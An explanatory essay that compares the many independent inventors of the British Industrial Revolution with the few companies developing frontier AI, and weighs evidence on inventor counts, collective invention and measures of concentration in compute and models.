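# Dispersed invention in the Industrial Revolution and concentrated AI development compared

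## The comparison and the three questions it raises

The Industrial Revolution was the period from about 1760 to 1830 when British producers mechanised cotton spinning, put steam engines to work in mines and mills, and found better ways to make iron. Technology also advanced in brewing, paper, glass, cement and shipbuilding, according to *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (Meisenzahl and Mokyr, 2011), which calls the period the first in which technological progress became a major factor in economic growth. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often use it as a precedent, reasoning that a burst of invention sped up economic growth after millennia of slow growth and that AI might do the same again.

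Thousands of craftsmen, engineers and amateurs, most of them working independently of one another, improved the technology of industrial Britain, while a few well-funded companies build the most capable AI systems. Whether this difference makes the Industrial Revolution a poor precedent for AI depends on what a forecaster wants to infer from it.

### Why forecasters use the precedent

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives the plainest version of the argument. Output per person in industrial countries has long grown at a roughly constant rate, but that steadiness looks like an anomaly over a longer span of history. Growth sped up when the Industrial Revolution began, and the two economists see no reason to insist that it cannot speed up again. This answers the objection that the growth rate is fixed, without estimating how likely faster growth is. Some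 writers build the comparison into their definitions. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the Centre for Future Generations, quotes a definition of transformative AI as a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses data in which the growth of gross world product (the output of all countries together) first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. So one tenfold rise took some 6,400 years and the next about 500. Another tenfold rise would bring growth to 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for "explosive" growth.

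Davidson explains the pattern with a feedback loop. More ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose, so the loop broke and growth levelled off. AI systems that could replace human workers in both research and production would restore the loop, because extra output would pay for more AI systems. Davidson calls explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. For near-term forecasts, he gives more weight to the steady growth of the last 150 years because the data for that period are better.

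Other versions of the comparison rely on different mechanisms. The forum post *Explosive growth from substitution* attributes Britain's takeoff to technology that let producers use less land, the traditional limit on production, and suggests that AI could let them use less labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year among humans. The paper estimates that AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. It forecasts a century of technical progress in under ten years if that continues after the two totals become comparable.

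All of these arguments depend on quantities of people, land, labour or research effort. None of them considers the number of separate organisations behind that effort. In a loop like Davidson's, a thousand inventors have the same effect whether they share one employer or have none.

### The objection

Critics of the precedent start from the difference between many independent inventors and a few companies. Independent inventors try different things, and nobody can veto a strange idea. If this independence helped cause the Industrial Revolution in Britain, then a world in which a few companies do the inventing has lost part of that cause. The usual explanation for the small number of companies is cost. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* contrasts Facebook, which a student could create in a college dormitory, with a leading AI model, which takes hundreds of millions of dollars in hardware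 and power, if not billions.

The contrast has already turned up in politics. In September 2026 Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, told the United Nations that AI could resemble a new Renaissance or a new Industrial Revolution, by which he meant upheaval. Koopman (2026), in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, replies that Altman has it backwards. Koopman argues that a few rich patrons ran the Renaissance, while the Industrial Revolution let ordinary people innovate, and that the regulation AI executives now ask for would bring patronage back. Koopman runs the Abundance Institute, an advocacy group, and his history is loose. His examples of everyday innovators are the Wright brothers, American bicycle mechanics who came more than a century after the spinning machines. His article is a useful statement of the objection but offers weak evidence for it.

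Carl Benedikt Frey offers a better case in an article for the IMF (2025). The Soviet Union had plenty of scientific talent and invested heavily in computing, including a counterpart to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow, where the central government directed the work. In California, inventors moved between start-ups that ran many experiments at once. Frey attributes the difference in results to institutions. The comparison is attractive because both countries had enough scientists, but they differed in much else, such as prices and the right to found a firm. Also, unlike the Soviet state, an AI company cannot forbid a competitor to exist.

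Concentrated research is much older than AI. Frank Neffke of the Complexity Science Hub, whose comments appear in Labcompare's *Study*, likens the laboratories of Google, Facebook and Amazon to Bell Labs, the twentieth-century corporate laboratory whose work led to several Nobel prizes. A comparison of 1780 with 2026 spans the whole rise of the corporate laboratory, so a forecaster should be careful about attributing all of the difference to AI.

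### Who did the inventing in Britain

Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, uses the name Industrial Enlightenment for the eighteenth-century movement that joined natural philosophy (the science of the day) to craft practice and spread practical knowledge. Nuvolari (2026), in *Innovation as economic history*, stresses that the movement made useful knowledge much cheaper to produce, store and pass on. In Mokyr's work, the engineer John Smeaton represents the movement. He built scale models of waterwheels, measured how each design performed, and cared more about which worked best than about why. The historian Anton Howes, in Works in Progress' *What makes Joel Mokyr great*, illustrates the joining of science and craft with a scientist who knows that air has weight and a glassworker who knows how to make a long tube. Neither could get far alone, but together they could make a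 barometer.

Robert Allen, another economic historian, gives a rival explanation, which Nuvolari also sets out. British wages were high and British energy was cheap, so machines that saved labour and burned coal paid for themselves in Britain before they did elsewhere. Nuvolari suspects that the two explanations will prove complementary, but the choice between them affects the comparison with AI. If incentives were the main cause, they largely explain why there were so many inventors, and a few companies with equally strong incentives might do as well as those inventors did.

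In their study of a sample of 759 mechanics and engineers, Meisenzahl and Mokyr distinguish three roles. A major inventor makes a breakthrough that removes a bottleneck and opens a new line of work. A tweaker improves, adapts and debugs an existing invention. An implementer builds, installs, operates and maintains the equipment, which takes a great deal of skill but no originality. They admit that the line between tweakers and implementers is blurry. Some people filled all three roles.

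James Watt's steam engine shows why the roles depended on one another. Watt complained in 1765 that his main hindrance was "always smith-work", because he could not find people to make the parts well enough. He succeeded partly because John Wilkinson could bore accurate cylinders and because Watt had gifted employees such as William Murdoch. Meisenzahl and Mokyr think that artisans would have run into diminishing returns without major inventors, and that major inventors without skilled workmen would have produced curiosities, like Leonardo da Vinci's machines.

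Inventions can also be divided into microinventions and macroinventions. A microinvention is a small or medium improvement to an existing technique, while a macroinvention, such as the steam engine, is a major new technique that opens a line of further improvement. Mokyr originally defined macroinventions more narrowly, by their novelty rather than their economic effect. Howes gives the example of the hot-air balloon, an idea that came out of the blue. Meisenzahl and Mokyr widen the term to include inventions that had a large impact without being dramatic new insights, such as the spinning mule. The broader sense suits a comparison with AI better, because it is easier to trace what followed from a technique than to agree on how original it was. Anyone counting macroinventions still has to say which definition they are using, because it changes the count.

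Historians also speak of collective invention, in which rival producers openly share designs and results and build on one another's.

AI has its tweakers and implementers too. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of how technologies spread, who holds that ordinary engineers matter more than heroic inventors for wide adoption. The article complains that public attention stays fixed on the laboratories. Comparing a handful of AI companies with thousands of British mechanics therefore means comparing major inventors with tweakers and implementers, and the contrast would look extreme even if nothing about invention had changed.

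### The terms for AI development

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. Computers run the model on huge quantities of text, images or practice tasks, measure how far its output falls short, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat. Compute is the processing power used to train models, test them and run them for users. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains models at or near the best capability of the day.

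An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters (also called weights), so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. The developer may still keep the training data and the training method secret.

Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If last year's method needed 100 units of compute to reach some test score and this year's needs 25, efficiency has risen fourfold.

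For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score for each model, so that models can be compared even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the difference between two scores is meaningful in points but not as a percentage. The scores can also be used to measure a lag, the time a follower needs to reach a level the leader has already reached. If one company reaches a certain score in January and a rival reaches it in September, the lag is eight months.

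### Four meanings of "concentrated"

People who call AI development concentrated may have any of four things in mind, and each calls for its own measurement.

| Meaning | What to measure in industrial Britain | What to measure in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Separate inventors and firms | Developers at or near the frontier |
| Unequal inputs | Distribution of capital and skilled labour | Largest firms' shares of compute and research staff |
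| Restricted flow of knowledge | Secrecy and patents, against publication and open exchange | Unpublished methods, against papers and open-weight models |
| Few owners of the results | Who took the profits and controlled use | Who takes the revenue and decides on access |

A made-up example shows that an industry with only one actor can still try many ideas and share knowledge freely. Suppose one industry consists of a single firm that runs 5,000 experiments a year, and another consists of 500 workshops that run ten each. Counted by actors, the first industry is as concentrated as possible, yet both run the same number of experiments. If the firm lets its teams follow their own hunches while the workshops all copy one fashionable machine, the firm tries a wider range of ideas. If the firm also publishes its methods while the workshops guard theirs, knowledge flows more freely in the industry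 with one actor.

Dispersed inventors can keep their methods secret, and a few large companies can share their tools. Many skilled workmen in Meisenzahl and Mokyr's sample relied on secrecy to profit from their innovations. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* names Google and Facebook as the maintainers of TensorFlow and PyTorch, then the most popular software frameworks for AI research. Both frameworks are free to use. But free software does not supply the compute needed to train a large model, so knowledge can be open while access to other inputs is very unequal.

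Ownership can also be separate from invention. Forward Future's *No, Anthropic Won’t Be the Only Company Left*, a newsletter commentary, argues that AI models are hard to protect and easy to learn from. If so, much of the profit may go to whoever controls a scarce input that every developer needs, such as chips or data centres, rather than to the company that invented the models. This forecast may be wrong, but it describes a possible world with many inventors and few owners, where counting inventors would not show how concentrated ownership was.

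### Pace, jumps and control

The first inference people draw from the difference is about the pace of technical progress. Fewer independent inventors may try fewer approaches, as Frey's Soviet case suggests, while a large company can pay for experiments that no workshop could afford. Technical progress and economic growth also need separate measures, because a forecaster who treats them as the same thing will misread the precedent even before considering who invents. Meisenzahl and Mokyr point out that measured growth in Britain was low during the Industrial Revolution, partly because the improving industries were still a small share of the economy.

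The comparison also raises the question of lumpiness, the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. A technique can improve tenfold in a single step or through a hundred compounded improvements of about 2.3% each. One company can make a hundred small improvements, so it isn't obvious that a few companies with a few enormous training runs will produce big steps, though it seems natural to expect them to.

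Control covers both containment and steering. Containment means keeping an advance within the firm or country that made it. Steering means deliberately changing the direction or speed of a technology by law, agreement, funding or restraint. Having few developers appears to help with both, but one can succeed where the other fails. A law may still limit the use of a method that has leaked to every rival, and a company may keep a method secret even when no government can influence its development.

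Mokyr asks who will control and regulate AI in the *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025). In an episode of Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*, his worries include the loss of contestability, the chance for newcomers to challenge a dominant firm. So although having few developers might make AI easier to steer, it could also leave the steering to the dominant firms, which is close to Koopman's fear about regulation.

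The sensible order is to measure concentration in both cases first and then test each inference separately. Measurement comes first because the inferences depend on different meanings of concentration. Pace depends heavily on inputs and on the variety of things tried, while containment depends on the flow of knowledge. Steering depends on how many actors there are and on whether they all need something a government can reach. The inferences need separate tests because concentration could, for example, make AI easier to steer without changing the pace of progress.

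The evidence for the two cases is uneven. Historians know what the steam engine led to, though they have better records of the inventors who are still remembered. AI is at an early stage. In Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025), Mokyr compares predicting its effects now to asking Thomas Newcomen, who built an early steam engine, how his invention would change the world.

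## Counting the inventors of industrial Britain

Nobody took a census of inventors in industrial Britain, so every count starts from a list compiled by a historian and depends heavily on the criteria for inclusion. The most detailed list, by Meisenzahl and Mokyr, covers 759 engineers, mechanics, chemists and craftsmen born between 1660 and 1830. They wanted the layer just below the famous inventors, so most of the people listed spent their careers building, running and improving machines rather than inventing new ones.

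### Who got onto the list

Meisenzahl and Mokyr counted people who had enough technical skill to appear in the historical literature and had made at least one improvement. A patent or any mention of an invention, however small, counted as an improvement. They excluded anyone whose role was purely commercial and most people who left no trace outside the patent records. The names come mainly from a biographical dictionary of civil engineers, an international dictionary of the history of technology, the Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles, online lists of railway engineers and specialist histories of single industries. The final list has 758 men and one woman, Eleanor Coade, who invented a process for making artificial stone.

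The table groups them by sector, using Meisenzahl and Mokyr's counts. Thirty-five people worked in two sectors and count as half a person in each, so some counts are fractions. The last three columns are percentages of each sector.

| Sector | People | Share of the list | Took out no patent | Published or joined a society | No known training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles | 193 | 25% | 19% | 9% | 80% |
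| Roads, railways and canals | 89.5 | 12% | 56% | 71% | 22% |
| Other engineering | 148 | 19% | 39% | 75% | 30% |
| Instruments | 90.5 | 12% | 65% | 74% | 24% |
| Iron and metals | 51 | 7% | 29% | 43% | 31% |
| Construction | 42 | 6% | 65% | 68% | 33% |
| Six smaller sectors | 145 | 19% | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| All | 759 | 100% | 40% | 52% | 41% |

Textiles make up a quarter of the list. The share peaked at just under a third, among people born between 1800 and 1814, so a history of cotton alone leaves out most of the people on the list.

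The 759 inventors on the list were never all working at once, so it would be a mistake to compare that total with the number of people or firms developing AI today. If each inventor worked from age 25 to 60, those active in 1815 were born between 1755 and 1790. The list has about 250 people born in those years, about a third of the total.

### Training, patents and livelihood

Meisenzahl and Mokyr could determine what training about 450 people had received. Two thirds of them had served an apprenticeship, and about a quarter had gone to university. A law of 1563 had required apprenticeship in many trades. Parliament repealed it in 1814, yet the proportion of apprentices among people born after 1800 stayed at about two thirds, so apprenticeship evidently didn't depend on the law.

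Patents are a poor guide to how many people were inventing. Even on this list of 759 inventors, which favours the successful, 40% never took out a patent, 25% took out one, 24% two to five, 6% six to ten, and 5% more than ten. Patents were expensive before the reform of 1851, judges were often unsympathetic to patent holders, and some engineers objected to patents on principle. William Murdoch, Watt's employee, patented three minor advances and left more important ones unpatented.

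The two economists could also establish the livelihoods of about 600 people. Of these, 64% were owners or independent operators throughout their careers, another 14% were for part of their careers, and the remaining 22% were salaried managers or employees. More than half of the owners had a partner at some stage. Most of them relied on their reputation for work, either selling something slightly better than their competitors did or winning commissions because clients had heard that they were good.

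Meisenzahl and Mokyr regard the list as the small visible part of a much larger group, the top 3–5% of the labour force by skill. It included engineers, millwrights (who built and repaired mill machinery), clockmakers, instrument makers and the better carpenters and metalworkers. Nobody can give the size of this group to better than a factor of ten. Meisenzahl and Mokyr estimate tens of thousands of people, nearly all of them now untraceable, but their percentage implies a larger number. Great Britain had over ten million inhabitants in 1801, and if four million of them worked, the top 3–5% would be 120,000 to 200,000 people. Their conclusion mentions only "a few thousand individuals" who may have carried the Industrial Revolution, presumably meaning those who made a difference rather than everyone with the skill to do so.

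There is less doubt that the group was unusually large for its time. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda note in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* that contemporaries credited much of Britain's success to its abundant artisan skills, above all in metalworking, and that employers all over Europe wanted those skills.

### How knowledge moved between people

Much of what these people knew was tacit, so learners had to pick it up by working beside someone who had it. A historian quoted by Meisenzahl and Mokyr says that puddlers, the ironworkers who stirred molten metal to make wrought iron, trained "by doing, not by talking". Apprenticeship passed on this knowledge and produced long chains of masters and pupils. The best-known chain runs from Joseph Bramah to Henry Maudslay to James Nasmyth, all machine builders.

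Skilled people also changed employers and trades, and took their methods with them. Watt remarked in 1794 that many of his craftsmen had trained as millwrights, architects or surveyors. The Scottish engineer Peter Ewart worked for Watt's firm, went into business with two cotton manufacturers, opened his own mill in 1811 and ended his career at the Admiralty. Counting him under one firm would leave out most of what he did to spread knowledge.

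Consulting engineers did the same thing on a larger scale. John Smeaton took out only one patent despite making a vast number of improvements, because he earned his living by advising. Consultants have a reason to display their ideas, because they have to show clients that they can improve things. They also carry what they learn from one job to the next.

Publications and societies reached people who never met. In Meisenzahl and Mokyr's sample, 13% only published, 14% only belonged to a scientific or technical society, and 25% did both. Some sent descriptions and puzzles to the *Ladies' Diary*, a journal that explained improvements in the arts and sciences to women. An engineer, Henry Beighton, edited it for three decades. The total of 52% could be too low, because many obscure provincial journals and clubs left few records, or too high, because publishing or joining a society is one of the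 ways a minor engineer gets into the historical record.

Less scholarly meeting places may have mattered too. *The diffusion of knowledge during the British Industrial Revolution* relates the numbers of Masonic lodges, friendly societies (mutual insurance clubs), libraries and booksellers to new patents and to exhibits at the Great Exhibition of 1851. An increase of one standard deviation in these networks was associated with a rise of a third to a half of a standard deviation in patents or exhibits. The association is sizeable, though a thriving industrial town could presumably also support more booksellers. Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2026), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, use a growth model and British and French patents to estimate how hard it was for inventors in each country to get at existing knowledge, since easier access is one leading explanation of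 Britain's advantage.

### Howes's larger list

Anton Howes has compiled a longer list for a different purpose. According to *Innovators working together* (van Dulken, 2016), an early version covered 677 innovators from 1651 to 1851, at least 83% of whom shared innovation instead of keeping everything to themselves. By the time Howes discussed it on the podcast Economics Detective (2017), the list had passed 1,000 people and went back to 1551. A large fraction of them had developed technology in industries outside their expertise, and many knew one another.

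In *Capitalism's Cradle*, Howes mentions a carpenter who transformed clockmaking, a lawyer who developed artillery and an art dealer who sold his collection to lay an underwater telegraph line. He concludes that people became innovators because other innovators inspired them. The abstract of one of his papers, reproduced on Upcarta, describes an "improving mentality" as a frame of mind in which people saw room for improvement where others saw none. On his website, Howes calls innovation a practice that spreads from person to person.

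This account challenges the emphasis on trained competence, but the two lists are compatible. A person can learn to work with machines in one trade and then invent in another. Meisenzahl and Mokyr's own sample includes many outsiders in textiles, such as Richard Arkwright, who had trained as a wigmaker, and Edmund Cartwright, who had trained as a clergyman. The disagreement is over whether skill or the habit of looking for improvements was scarce. Britain's advantage lay in its workshops if skill was scarce, or in how often people met someone who already looked for improvements if that habit was.

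In the 83%, Howes counts lecturing about innovation, funding it and advising on it, as well as publishing, as ways of spreading it. A manufacturer could do any of these and still keep his best process secret. People who lectured and published are also easier for historians to find. The figure is good evidence that openness was respectable among prominent innovators, but weaker evidence of how freely rivals exchanged working designs.

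### Collective invention at the blast furnaces

The classic study of rivals exchanging designs is Robert Allen's 1983 work on ironmaking in Cleveland, a district of north Yorkshire. Allen introduced the term "collective invention" for this practice. The Cleveland firms ran blast furnaces, towers in which heated air burns coke to melt iron out of its ore. A better furnace burned less coke per ton of iron.

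Furnace builders had no theory for predicting the effect of a taller tower or a hotter blast, so they had to build one to find out. Sonali Shah stresses this lack of theory in a summary of Allen's study in P2P Foundation's *User Firms in the 18th Century Iron Industry* (the study is actually about the nineteenth century). A firm that needed a new furnace could make it somewhat different from the existing ones, run it, and see how much coke it used.

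The blog post *Collective invention* (2004) describes two ways the result then spread in Allen's account, through informal contacts between firms and through the meetings and publications of engineering societies. Competitors and newcomers could easily learn the best current practice, so the next firm to build a furnace could start from the best one so far and change something again. Firms did not need research departments, because every experiment was a furnace that some firm wanted anyway.

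*English Improvements in Smelting Iron Ores*, a Scientific American article from the period, records how quickly the Yorkshire furnaces changed. Six years earlier, they had resembled those in Staffordshire and burned 30 to 36 hundredweight of coke per ton of iron (a hundredweight is a twentieth of a ton). By the time of the article, they stood 75 to 105 feet high and burned between 28 hundredweight and 16 or less. The midpoint of the range had fallen by a third, from 33 to 22. The article adds that height, width and blast temperature had all increased together, so it was very hard to tell which had caused the improvement. Firms could find a better design this way without learning why it was better.

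To illustrate the value of sharing results, suppose ten firms each build a furnace every five years. A firm that learns only from its own furnaces sees two results in a decade. If all ten share, it sees twenty, but its rivals also see its two. Sharing benefits the firm as long as the other eighteen results are worth more to it than the head start it gives up. That is likely when nobody can predict which change will work and each change brings a modest gain.

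Cleveland's tall furnaces date from the decades after 1850, so on their own they provide little evidence about the years 1760 to 1830. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, supplies some of the missing evidence from the pumping engines of the Cornish mines, and argues that such settings were a crucial source of innovation alongside individual inventors and firms. Bessen and Nuvolari argue more broadly that accumulating evidence makes knowledge sharing look far from exceptional. But a few well-documented industries cannot establish how common it was across the economy, and the textile figures suggest that it varied a great deal.

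Collective invention also complicates the idea of dispersal. Cleveland's furnaces belonged to many firms, but each builder started out knowing what the others had learned, so their work was close to a single research programme whose costs the firms shared.

### How far the picture of dispersal holds

Every list of this kind suffers from survival bias, the distortion from counting only cases that left a record. Meisenzahl and Mokyr admit that they cannot presume their sample is representative. Most competent technicians and most failed attempts at invention left no record. As a result, the lists miss minor figures and make British invention look more concentrated than it was. The sources also favour some trades. The dictionary of civil engineers gives fourteen pages to John Rennie, who built bridges and docks, and a page and a half to Maudslay, the instrument and machine maker. It largely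 leaves out textiles, chemicals, paper and glass.

To see how much fame distorts the picture, Meisenzahl and Mokyr picked out the 72 people on their list whom Mokyr had mentioned in two earlier books, such as Watt, Smeaton and Arkwright. Among people whose training is known, about two thirds had served an apprenticeship, both in this famous group and on the whole list. When people with unknown training are included, the famous group's share is higher, 54% against 40%, because training is on record for most of them but missing for 41% of the whole list. The famous inventors were more likely to hold many patents, with 21% taking out more than ten, against 5% of the whole list. They were about 15 of the 35 people with that many patents, though they make up less than a tenth of the list. Part of this difference may be circular, since having many patents helps to make an inventor famous.

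Textiles do not fit the picture of a sociable, open engineering culture well. Only 9% of people in textiles published or joined a society, compared with two thirds of everyone else, and 81% took out at least one patent, compared with 53%. Meisenzahl and Mokyr suggest that textile machines were easy for rivals to copy and required little science, so the people who built them had more reason to patent and fewer links to the scientific world. They warn against generalising from textiles to the whole Industrial Revolution. The openness of other industries does not generalise to textiles either, so collective invention is a poor description of the industry most people think of first when they hear "Industrial Revolution".

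The two economists argue that artisans and great inventors needed each other. Europe had had sophisticated artisans since the late Middle Ages, and if they could have produced an industrial revolution by themselves, it is hard to see why they waited until the late eighteenth century. The economists also point to inventions that crossed the Channel. Continuous papermaking, the Jacquard loom, chlorine bleaching, food canning and the steam-driven printing press all came from continental inventors, and a substantial number of such inventions were first applied in Britain. A Swiss visitor in 1727 thought English workmen uninventive but admirable at finishing what the French and Germans had begun. On this view, Britain's special strength was the dispersed work of improvement, while a few dozen major inventors, some of them foreigners, made the initial breakthroughs.

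Even dispersed invention was the work of a minority. A group defined as the top 3–5% by skill leaves out at least 95% of the workforce, and the sample includes only one woman. Meisenzahl and Mokyr doubt that the average education of labourers made much difference to the outcome. Industrial Britain had many independent decision-makers, but they belonged to a small skilled elite.

That elite was also becoming more organised. The economist Walker Hanlon presents quantitative evidence that how people did innovation and design work changed fundamentally during the Industrial Revolution, as engineering became a profession. Specialists were already replacing gifted amateurs while the classic inventions were still appearing.

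### From the workshop to the corporate laboratory

Companies then put the specialists on their payrolls. The news report that carried Frank Neffke's comparison of AI laboratories with Bell Labs drew on *Inventing Modern Invention*, a study of American patents by Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024). They digitised half a million pages of patent yearbooks covering some 1.6 million patents, matched about 46% of the inventors to census records, and matched firms to national surveys of industrial research laboratories.

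The company laboratory came from the German chemical industry. By the 1870s and 1880s, dye makers such as BASF and Hoechst had research laboratories as a regular part of the firm. American companies still tended to buy inventions from outsiders. In 1885 the head of American Bell's patent department wrote that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". AT&T, which grew out of the same business, later owned Bell Labs. Americans changed their minds when the First World War cut off German dyes and chemicals, and a flurry of new laboratories followed. Hartog and colleagues date the take-off to the early 1920s. Company mergers, the growth of universities and the habit of assigning patents to firms had all been under way for decades, so they consider these at best a partial explanation. They think a change in attitudes to science and industrial research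 probably triggered the take-off, but they take no strong stance because its cause is not their main concern.

By the 1940s engineers made up 0.7% of the American labour force and produced a quarter of the patents. Firms with research laboratories accounted for more than 40% of the patents that went to teams. Almost all the growth in teamwork between 1920 and 1945 was inside firms, and independent inventors were hardly more likely to work in teams than before. Independents were still taking out patents in the 1940s, but they were no longer the typical inventors. *The Organization and Finance of Invention in Cleveland, 1890-1920* (Lamoreaux, Levenstein and Sokoloff, 2003) describes a general assumption among scholars that complex technology and the difficulty of buying inventions on the market doomed the independent inventor, which overstates the decline.

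Hartog and colleagues also tested whether the laboratories produced more original work. They counted a patent as novel if it listed a combination of technology classes that no earlier patent had listed. About 5.4% of patents between 1856 and 1945 met this definition. The rate for teams in firms with laboratories was 3.3 percentage points higher than for lone independent inventors who were not engineers. Independent teams did no better than those lone inventors, so the organisation around the team seems to have mattered, although these are correlations and an unusual combination need not be useful. The advantage shrank after 1945, and in the last quarter of the century teams in firms produced fewer novel combinations than independent teams.

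The laboratories narrowed the range of people who invented. In the 1940s the share of women among laboratory inventors was about a seventh of the share among independent inventors. Invention also moved back into a few mostly large cities after spreading out during the late nineteenth century.

This evidence is all American, and Britain's path was different. Hartog and colleagues point out that engineers had transformed British invention by the 1820s, a century before they did so in the United States, and that the American engineers did it as members of corporate teams. Still, lone craftsmen had stopped being the leading inventors in the world's most advanced economy decades before anyone built an AI model. A forecaster who contrasts Smeaton with OpenAI is therefore measuring both the movement of inventors into companies and the narrowing of the AI frontier to very few companies. The laboratory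 era accounts only for the first change, since the surveys that Hartog and colleagues used, which began in 1920, list 7,990 industrial research laboratories.

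## Measuring how concentrated AI development is

Chips, data centres and AI models are easier to count than millwrights, so the evidence on AI is better than the evidence on industrial Britain. But how concentrated AI development appears still depends on the measure. It can look like a contest between two companies if one counts record-setting models, or among nine if one counts companies close behind the leader.

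Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues for judging concentration across the whole supply chain instead of by the number of models on offer. Several models may run in the same company's data centres or on the same supplier's chips, so a customer with many models to choose from may have little real choice. The article reviews existing research and does not calculate a measure of concentration, but its point is sound and is a good reason to measure each layer of the supply chain separately.

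### Choosing a measure

A count of firms is the simplest measure, but it gives a giant and a start-up equal weight. The combined share of the top few firms reflects their size, but not how evenly that share is divided among them. The usual index that takes every firm's size into account is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. Ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of firms, which is how many equal firms would produce the same score.

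| Layer | Measure that suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Share of the top few owners, and the index | Owners differ greatly in size |
| Capital spending | Share of the top few firms in one kind of spending | Different kinds of spending overlap, so they cannot be added |
| Research staff | Share of researchers at the largest developers | A count of laboratories ignores their size |
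| Frontier models | Number of developers within a stated distance of the best | A ranking turns tiny differences into wins and losses |
| Published ideas | Share of a leading model's methods that came from outside its developer | A count of papers gives trivial ideas full weight |
| Use | Number of people who can modify a model, as well as the number who use it | Using a model is not the same as improving it |

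### Chips, data centres and spending

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the largest holding, around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022 in Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

Five companies hold 71% of compute, but its ownership might still fall short of the index's "highly concentrated" line. Google's 25% contributes 625 points. If the other four companies split their combined 46% equally, they add about 530, for a total near 1,150. If one of them matches Google and another holds all the rest, the total is about 1,700. The owners of the other 29% would raise the score, though only slightly if there are many of them.

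The supply of chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI notes that about three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips of its own design, while the other four companies rely mostly on Nvidia. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

However, the companies that own AI chips are often different from those that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own huge numbers of chips, but those companies also use the chips for other purposes or rent them out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five large American developers had available in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the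 Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Best estimate (millions of H100s) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

Among these five, the index is about 2,200 and the effective number of firms is 4.5, so they are fairly evenly matched. The intervals are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the estimates combine disclosed electric power, reported spending and some guesswork. The estimates also leave out the Chinese developers.

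Measured concentration also depends on which total is used. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. If the five developers use less than half of it, OpenAI's share of the world total is under 15%, about half its share in the table. The share in the table is more useful for judging who leads among frontier developers, while the share of the world total is more useful for judging how much computing power is outside their control.

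All these shares can change quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart estimate that newly added capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. A company that falls behind in one year's purchases can therefore lose much of its share by the next.

Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. These figures don't show that OpenAI accounts for 5% of the spending, because they measure different things. When a cloud company builds a data centre and OpenAI rents it, the same facility is counted first in the cloud company's capital spending and then in OpenAI's compute spending. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, similarly warns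 against comparing venture investment, corporate capital spending and public research funding, because they are different statistical categories.

Chip ownership gives a cleaner estimate of who is buying. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute grew fivefold between early 2024 and late 2025, from 100 units to 500. The five cloud companies' holding would have grown from 63 units to 355, so they would have bought 292 of the 400 new units, or 73%. With threefold growth, their share of the new units would be 75%. Either way, they bought a larger share of the new chips than they held of the old ones, so this layer was becoming more concentrated.

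### Frontier models

AI development looks much more concentrated when measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Of the 26 models that set a new record on it, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI made 19, Anthropic five and Google two. OpenAI's share is 73%, the index of shares is about 5,800, and the effective number of developers is 1.7.

Anthropic has since set a record with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, which scored 174 against Astra's 169, as Bogaart and colleagues report. OpenAI has therefore set 19 of 27 records, or 70%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the other model at the top of the ECI. If it outscored Fable 5.2, OpenAI has set 20 of 28 records, or 71%.

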